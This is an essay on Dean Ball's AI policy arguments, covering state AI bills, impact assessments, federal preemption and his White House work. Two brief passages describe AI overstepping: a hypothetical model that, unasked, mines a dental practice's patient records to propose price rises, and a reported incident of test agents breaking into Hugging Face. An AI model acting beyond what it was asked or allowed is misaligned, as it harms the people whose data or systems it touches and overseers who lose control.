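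Getting users' consent would not be enough to comply, because people often paste in messages from others who have not consented, and the model can infer their emotions too. Another clause had no exception for consent. It banned systems capable of inferring race, sex, religion or political opinions from biometric data, except to label or filter lawfully acquired data. This would cover GPT-4o, which could tell from a recording of Ball's voice that he was a man. The EU's AI Act, from which he thought the Texan drafters had borrowed, bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools. The bill's wording supported Ball's reading, and he treated the ban as an accident of drafting.

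### The bank and the dentist

In December, Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* made a less polemical case with two examples. In the first, a bank trains a model on its own loan records to predict which borrowers will repay. Those records may reflect past discrimination, since until 1974 lenders could refuse a woman a loan unless a man co-signed. The model does one job, installing it takes time and money even without extra checks, and regulators already watch banks closely. Ball conceded that some extra checking would do little harm here and that the reasoning for it was "by no means wholly unsound".

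The second example is set in 2026, when the owner of a small dental practice tries a powerful general-purpose model on routine paperwork. The model completes the forms in seconds and designs a system that could cut the office's paperwork by 80 percent. In less than a minute it has also, without being asked, analyzed the patient records, built a statistical model of future dental needs and proposed new prices that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 percent.

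New prices could affect the cost of care for a protected group, so the dentist has to write an impact assessment, which must begin with the system's purpose and intended uses. But the dentist knows very little about what the system can do and, by Ball's account, can't gain real experience with it until the dentist has written the assessment. Ball called this a catch-22. The dentist could ask the AI to write the assessment, but might then need another assessment for that use.

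The example fits SB 205, the law Ball quoted in it, less well than he suggested. The law exempted systems meant for a narrow procedural task, which probably includes filling in forms. It also excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from writing assessments if they kept to the developer's intended uses, didn't train the system on their own data and passed on the developer's assessment. A small practice would often qualify, but perhaps not for the pricing model, which the AI builds from the practice's own records. In that case, the dentist could use the AI for paperwork without an assessment but would have to assess a plan to change what patients pay. Testing the AI on sample records, as the dentist does in the story, would need no assessment. Where an assessment was required, it had to contain only what the deployer could reasonably know.

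A larger firm is the harder case, since its staff may find new uses for a chatbot every week. Ball predicted five effects. Managers would centralise decisions about AI and leave staff little room to experiment. Committees would review each use and make the firm more cautious than the law required. Policies would become rigid, because any change could mean new paperwork. Employers would watch their staff more closely. Finally, citing Jeffrey Ding's research on how countries adopt general-purpose technologies, Ball predicted that AI would spread more slowly through the economy.

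Ball suggested that the bills exempt generative foundation models completely and define discrimination by intent instead of disparate impact. Both changes conflict with his own bank example. The first would let a bank escape the law by having a chatbot score its applicants, and the second would leave out discrimination by a model that picks up old prejudices from loan records, because no one intended it. Exempting general-purpose models in everyday office work, but not in lending or hiring, would have solved the dentist's problem and kept the safeguard that Ball found reasonable.

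### The case for the bills

About sixty legislators from both parties, including Capriglione and the sponsors of the Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia bills, gave their reasons in an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. They expected Congress to do nothing, as it had on privacy, and thought people wouldn't trust AI without safeguards. They wanted consumers to know when AI was making an important decision about them, and humans to oversee such decisions. Colorado's sponsors later said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that someone refused a home or a job by automated technology deserves to know the criteria and be able to correct mistakes.

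Ball replied that discrimination was already illegal. He told a reader of Hyperdimensional that the real choice was between enforcing the law after an offence and policing AI in advance. In 2025 he reviewed some of the evidence of harm. The Washington Post had found eight false arrests caused by faulty facial recognition, which he considered few among thousands of arrests. Hospital software trained on past spending had recommended less care for black patients because less had been spent on their care. He called the software badly designed but doubted that such cases justified the cost of the new laws.

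Enforcement after the fact would work poorly in the hospital case, because a patient who gets less care can't see the model or compare scores with other patients, and so is unlikely to know there is anything to sue over. That is a good argument for notifying patients and testing the model before use, but a weaker one for requiring a long written report, which may not include a useful test.

There is little evidence on the assessments' costs or benefits. For costs, Ball borrowed an estimate made before ChatGPT existed and for a different law, the EU's AI Act. It projected that the act would typically add 5 to 15 percent to spending on AI, and at most 17 percent. Neither he nor the readers who argued with him cited any measurement of whether assessments reduce discrimination.

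Some experts who didn't share Ball's politics also had doubts. A witness told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that a large share of algorithmic harms probably can't be foreseen. *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* argues from the other side that regulators rely too narrowly on impact assessments, and that managing AI's risks assumes from the start that people should use it. Consumer groups disliked the bills' exemption for cases with "sufficient human review", according to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. They feared that one employee rubber-stamping a machine's output would be enough to qualify.

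Ball's readers also objected in Hyperdimensional's comments. One thought it "totally crazy" for a dentist to reorganise a business around a system that nobody there understood, and wanted some required check, even if an impact assessment was a poor one. Ball sympathised, but preferred independent organisations that would test AI and take on some of the risk, as insurers do. Another reader pointed out that employers already document how they avoid discrimination in hiring. Ball asked for an example of a law that had required a civil-rights assessment of a particular technology, such as office computers in the 1990s. The reader replied only by citing hiring again. Hiring is a fair comparison when AI chooses the candidates, but not for most of what an office does with a chatbot.

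### The Future of Privacy Forum

In the Texas post, Ball wrote that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank funded largely by business, was leading a multi-state campaign and had drafted the core of the bill. FPF ran an AI working group for state lawmakers, and Capriglione sat on its steering committee with the sponsors of similar bills in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2024) described itself as a neutral facilitator for a group of more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states. In February 2025 its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, said it had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation. He also announced that FPF would stop supporting the lawmakers' group in order to protect its own non-partisan reputation.

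Ball had disputed the claim of neutrality earlier that month. He pointed to identical passages in the bills, supportive articles by FPF staff and public thanks from legislators. He also said that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill. That looks exaggerated by his own list of states, since only six of the ten legislators whom FPF had named in October came from Colorado or a state on the list. The lawmakers had openly said that they were preparing model bills together, which is enough to explain the shared wording without a hidden author. Ball now wrote that it was impossible to say who had led the work, a much more cautious position than he had taken in the autumn.

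### What became of the bills

Virginia's HB 747 and Connecticut's SB 2 failed in 2024. Virginia's legislature passed a successor, HB 2094, in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. Connecticut's Senate passed a new SB 2 the same year, but the House never voted on it.

Capriglione introduced a much smaller Texas bill on 14 March 2025, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June. The new TRAIGA doesn't require private deployers to do impact assessments. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it states that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. The Council can advise but can't make binding rules. The new version also omits the clause that would have applied to GPT-4o.

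Colorado's law never took effect. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the law to the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged it on constitutional grounds, with the Justice Department's support, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). Four days later, the sponsor of SB 205 introduced a replacement, SB 189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May.

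SB 189 drops SB 205's duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It keeps most of SB 205's protections for people affected by decisions. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), deployers must tell consumers when they are dealing with a covered system and explain its role within 30 days of a decision that goes against them. Consumers can correct false data and ask for a meaningful human review. These duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). No company had to write an assessment under SB 205, so Ball's five predictions remain untested in Colorado.

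## What Ball proposed instead, and how much influence it had

Ball had worked out an alternative to new AI laws before he wrote about any of these bills. He largely finished his first public piece on AI, an essay for the journal National Affairs, in September 2023, and it came out in the spring 2024 issue. In Hyperdimensional's *A Classical Liberal Framework for AI Regulation*, he summarised its argument that existing law already anticipates most human misconduct, so governments should rely on it instead of writing a separate body of AI law or setting up an AI agency.

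His main reason was that people find out what an invention is for only as it spreads. Nobody in 1990 could have predicted that the web would produce Uber drivers and gaming influencers. Ball wanted society to go through the same process with AI, learn where existing law was too weak, and then have legislators fill the gaps. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, he wrote that AI was not improving "at a rate that would justify an emergency response", and he rejected the idea that America had to regulate before Europe or China did. He still seems to have made an exception for the largest developers, since this essay was probably the article in favour of reporting requirements that he had mentioned in February.

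### Standards, machines and public computing

Ball thought legislators were working in the wrong order. In "Science, Standards, Laws", an early post that the Alexander Hamilton Institute summarised, he called it "backwards" to punish developers for bad outcomes before anyone had technical standards for a properly functioning model. A reader of Hyperdimensional later made a similar point about bridges. Engineers had to learn why bridges collapse and how much spare strength they need before governments could require it. With AI, the reader wrote, people don't yet agree on what the dangers are. But if standards come before penalties, developers have little reason to agree on demanding ones.

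By July 2024, Ball had proposed in Hyperdimensional's *Where I Stand on the Biggest AI Issues* that government develop, among other things, technical standards, a coherent way to think about liability, public computing and digital infrastructure against deepfakes. Under his proposals, existing regulators and courts would handle most other problems using the rules they already had.

Where Ball did want new controls, he preferred to put them on physical goods, because these are much easier to control than digital files. Some AI models trained on biological data might help with parts of making a virus, but anyone who wants to make one also needs genetic material, so Ball proposed regulating the machines that synthesise DNA and RNA. He feared that rules on the models themselves would bring academic work with them to a halt. His approach is sensible for biological weapons, but it offers much less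 against cyberattacks, the other main danger in SB 1047, because a hacker needs no special equipment that a government could control.

Public computing was Ball's most expensive proposal. *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, published in Hyperdimensional a week after his first attack on SB 1047, argued that universities could no longer keep up with the big AI companies. Stanford had several hundred of Nvidia's best chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. The leading companies were also publishing less of their research. Ball thought outsiders needed computing power to study how models work and how to control them, partly because companies might otherwise make such discoveries and use them in ways the public would not like.

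Ball called the aim of CalCompute, SB 1047's public computing cluster, laudable. But he thought that a Californian project would favour Californian researchers, that other states would build rivals and compete for scarce chips, and that a state with a $68 billion deficit was badly placed to pay for one. He wanted Congress to expand the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme whose pilot had begun in January 2024. The pilot subsidised researchers' use of commercial cloud services, but Ball wanted the government eventually to own the computers, because renting costs more in the long run. The programme's planners estimated that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

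After the veto, Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, but he did not say what each should require. He offered them as questions and trusted the AI safety community to come up with something sensible. A longer agenda from late 2024, probably the post "Here's What I Think We Should Do", was more specific. According to *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*, a third-party summary of his work, he proposed requiring the leading AI companies to publish documents on how they manage risk and how their models behave. He also wanted a federal safety institute with a narrow remit, export controls on chips, and faster permits for power plants and data centres.

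### Deepfakes, preemption and private certification

Ball advised states to punish people who misuse AI. In October 2024 the Mercatus Center published his report *The Deepfake Challenge*. According to a summary of the report, some states' existing laws already protect people from deepfakes, while others leave gaps. Ball wanted legislators to fill the gaps by making people liable for spreading malicious fakes, and to avoid unenforceable mandates. He expected such laws to bring gradual progress rather than solve the problem.

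Ball wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI models themselves. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) made this case in June in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*. (Preemption means that federal law displaces state law.) Ball later drafted a federal bill, the BALANCE AI Act, with the lawyer Van Lindberg and Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future. Chau announced the bill in *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published in From the New World.

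The draft bill would have told courts to presume that the user, not the developer, was responsible for misuse of a model. If the user could show that the harm came from a failure of the model itself, the developer might bear some or all of the responsibility. The policy brief *Research-Level Pre-Emption for Artificial Intelligence Models* says the bill would also have treated anything a person made with AI as that person's own speech.

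This works well for ordinary fraud, where the victim can sue the person who committed it, but badly for the disasters that SB 1047 was about, because a hacker who causes $500 million of damage probably can't pay for it and may never be found. Neither Chau's post nor the summary of the brief lists any federal safety duty to replace the state rules that the bill would have displaced.

The draft also left the states free to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in medicine. Chau explained that established industries liked the status quo and would fight any attempt to preempt such state rules. So the bill would have preempted a law like SB 1047 but might have left much of Colorado's SB 205 in place, the kind of law that Ball disliked more.

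In April 2025, Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would in return be protected from tort suits (civil claims for damages) over customers' misuse of their models.

The proposal would address Ball's worry about California's Frontier Model Division by keeping officials from judging individual models. But developers would presumably choose their own certifiers, who would be tempted to go easy on them to keep their business. The government would have to prevent this, and the officials who authorised the certifiers would face the same political pressure that Ball expected to corrupt a regulator. A careless developer could also opt out, though it would then have no special protection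 in court.

### The libertarian label

Ball sounds like a libertarian when he writes about regulators. He argued in July 2024 that government agencies tend to grow in size and power whether or not they should. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* quotes him as saying he "opposes literally almost all AI regulation".

Many libertarians prefer liability lawsuits to regulation because courts step in only after someone claims to have been harmed. Ball wanted courts to apply existing law to AI, but he also wanted new legislation to protect developers from some of the suits that might follow.

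His plans for the state are harder to call libertarian. He wanted the government to own supercomputers, build public systems for payments and identity checks, regulate DNA synthesis and make the biggest AI companies report on their work. In the July post he called himself a "dispositional conservative" who liked much about how America regulated computers. "Classical liberal", his usual term, is the best of the three labels, because that tradition has always left some room for public works. "Libertarian-leaning" fairly describes his instincts about regulators, but it would lead a reader to expect him to oppose several things he supported.

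### Whether it is safe to wait

If the first serious misuse of AI is a catastrophe, legislators who wait for it will be too late. A Lawfare article makes a version of this objection, starting from a survey estimate of about 10 percent for the risk that AI wipes out humanity. The article concedes that the figure is only the best guess of published experts, but argues that regulators need not wait until the danger is "quantified to the last decimal place".

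Ball answered supporters of SB 1047 who worried about delay in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a few weeks before the veto. He thought that their objection depended on three beliefs, all of which had to be true:

- models would leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe;
- nobody would be able to control those models;
- governments would do nothing while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months.

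Ball found the first belief plausible. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the target as well as the attacker's skill, so a model that became just good enough to find weak points in valuable systems could do a lot of harm.

He considered four ways in which the second might come true. Someone might openly release a dangerous frontier model from the start, but this would take billions of dollars and, he thought, someone fanatical enough to do it. A company with a closed model might control it badly, but such companies monitor their customers and can detect patterns in users' attempts to get round the safeguards. Meta or Mistral might match a dangerous closed model and release theirs anyway, though Ball doubted that companies with investors and a public reputation would do so. A hostile government might build a dangerous model, but the threat of a lawsuit from California's Attorney General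 would hardly deter it.

On the third belief, Ball pointed to the pandemic, when the federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks. He added that the government could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to seize every leading AI company's chips and intellectual property. California's legislature had nearly enacted SB 1047 with no evidence of catastrophic capabilities.

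The pandemic is an awkward example for Ball, because those measures came after the virus had started to spread. Governments can react fast, but his critics were worried about harm that a fast reaction wouldn't undo. A reader suggested comparing AI with gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, instead of with the personal computer. Ball's discussion of closed models also covered what customers might do with them but left out what might go wrong inside the company. Monitoring customers would not have helped when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

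Ball concluded that the beliefs needed to reject his view "defy reason". That was too strong, since he accepted the first of them and had written that he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon. Supporters of the bill could also consider the whole scenario unlikely and still think it likely enough to justify the cost of precautions.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the first rules should produce evidence. It also objects that people who call for evidence-based policy don't always make substantive recommendations, a criticism Chau had already accepted when he announced the BALANCE AI Act. Ball's reporting and transparency proposals would have produced such evidence. On reporting and transparency, he was closer to SB 1047's supporters than the argument about timing suggests, and most of their remaining disagreement was about the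 bill's regulator and liability rules.

### Reach and effect in 2024

Hyperdimensional had a small audience in its first year. In July 2024 Ball reported that he had gained "well over 1,000" subscribers since January, and even his December total would be small for a newspaper columnist. But people who worked on AI policy read him, including Mowshowitz, and the link from Marginal Revolution had brought him early attention.

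Lawfare gave Ball a way to reach lawyers. On a Lawfare podcast, the host questioned a law professor about the claim in Ball and Rozenshtein's article that AI "doomers" were especially keen on SB 1047. Ball was a guest on *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), the episode Lawfare released the week of the veto. He also gave interviews to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, and to the Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI.

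It is much harder to show that any of this changed a law. Lawmakers removed several things that Ball had criticised in SB 1047, including the benchmark test, the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. But Anthropic also proposed its own amendments, and start-up investors and well-known researchers such as Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill. No legislator or staff member appears to have publicly credited Ball with a change. Lawmakers did little to address his most distinctive argument, that any AI regulator would become a political tool, since the Board would still have approved regulations.

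The veto is also weak evidence of Ball's influence. Ball had argued since the spring that computing thresholds were of limited use, and Newsom also objected to regulating models by their size. But Newsom wanted more attention to how people use AI, which was the approach Ball feared most.

In Texas, the final law dropped most of what Ball had attacked, but the Republican legislature had its own reasons to want a smaller law. Ball may have had a clearer effect on the Future of Privacy Forum, which denied any part in the Texas bill and stopped supporting the lawmakers' group within weeks of his post disputing its neutrality. The Forum was denying a charge Ball had made in print, though others may have made it too.

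### The White House

The best evidence that Ball's writing had influence is that he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, in the spring of 2025. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he was senior policy advisor for artificial intelligence and emerging technology there, and also a strategic advisor on AI to the National Science Foundation.

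Ball's main work there was *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's programme for AI, which the White House published in July 2025. 80,000 Hours describes him as its main staff writer, and Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, calls him its "primary staff drafter". Both descriptions imply that more senior officials made the decisions.

Much of the plan resembles what Ball had written in 2024. It encourages open-weight models, supports a lasting version of the National AI Research Resource and calls for faster permits for data centres. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, which is close to Ball's idea of controlling physical bottlenecks. Federal experts would work with developers to test frontier models for national-security risks. But the plan does not propose a law to make developers publish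 their safety plans. It is milder than the BALANCE AI Act on state regulation, since it would direct federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules but would not override those rules.

These similarities don't show that the ideas reached the plan through Ball. The research programme's pilot had begun under President Biden, and technology companies had long wanted faster permits. Ball probably influenced the plan's wording and choice of details more than its general direction.

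Ball left the White House after about five months. Lawfare interviewed him on his last day and released the episode on 14 August 2025. One of his several reasons for leaving was that people have to be honest with themselves about what they are good at, especially in the White House. He had been in the audience in July when President Trump called for a federal framework to preempt state AI laws. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, written after he left, he doubted that this was politically possible because Americans were too deeply divided over what AI is and should be. Those doubts also weaken his argument about timing, which relied on the federal government acting quickly once the danger was clear.

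### SB 53

California acted first, when Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Ball, by then impressed by reasoning models, backed it. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours the same month, he said government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive" and called the use of AI in bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously".

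Ball's support for SB 53 fits his promise in 2024 to change his mind if the evidence changed, but he might have supported the bill without any new evidence. The day after the veto, he had suggested separate bills on three subjects, and SB 53 covers two of them, transparency and whistleblower protection. It does not require outside audits. It also avoids two of his three main objections to SB 1047, because it creates no new AI regulator and no special liability for harm done with a model.

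SB 53 also applies its main duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This partly matches what Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) had recommended that July in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which was that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. But a company must also train a model with enough computing power before SB 53 applies to it.
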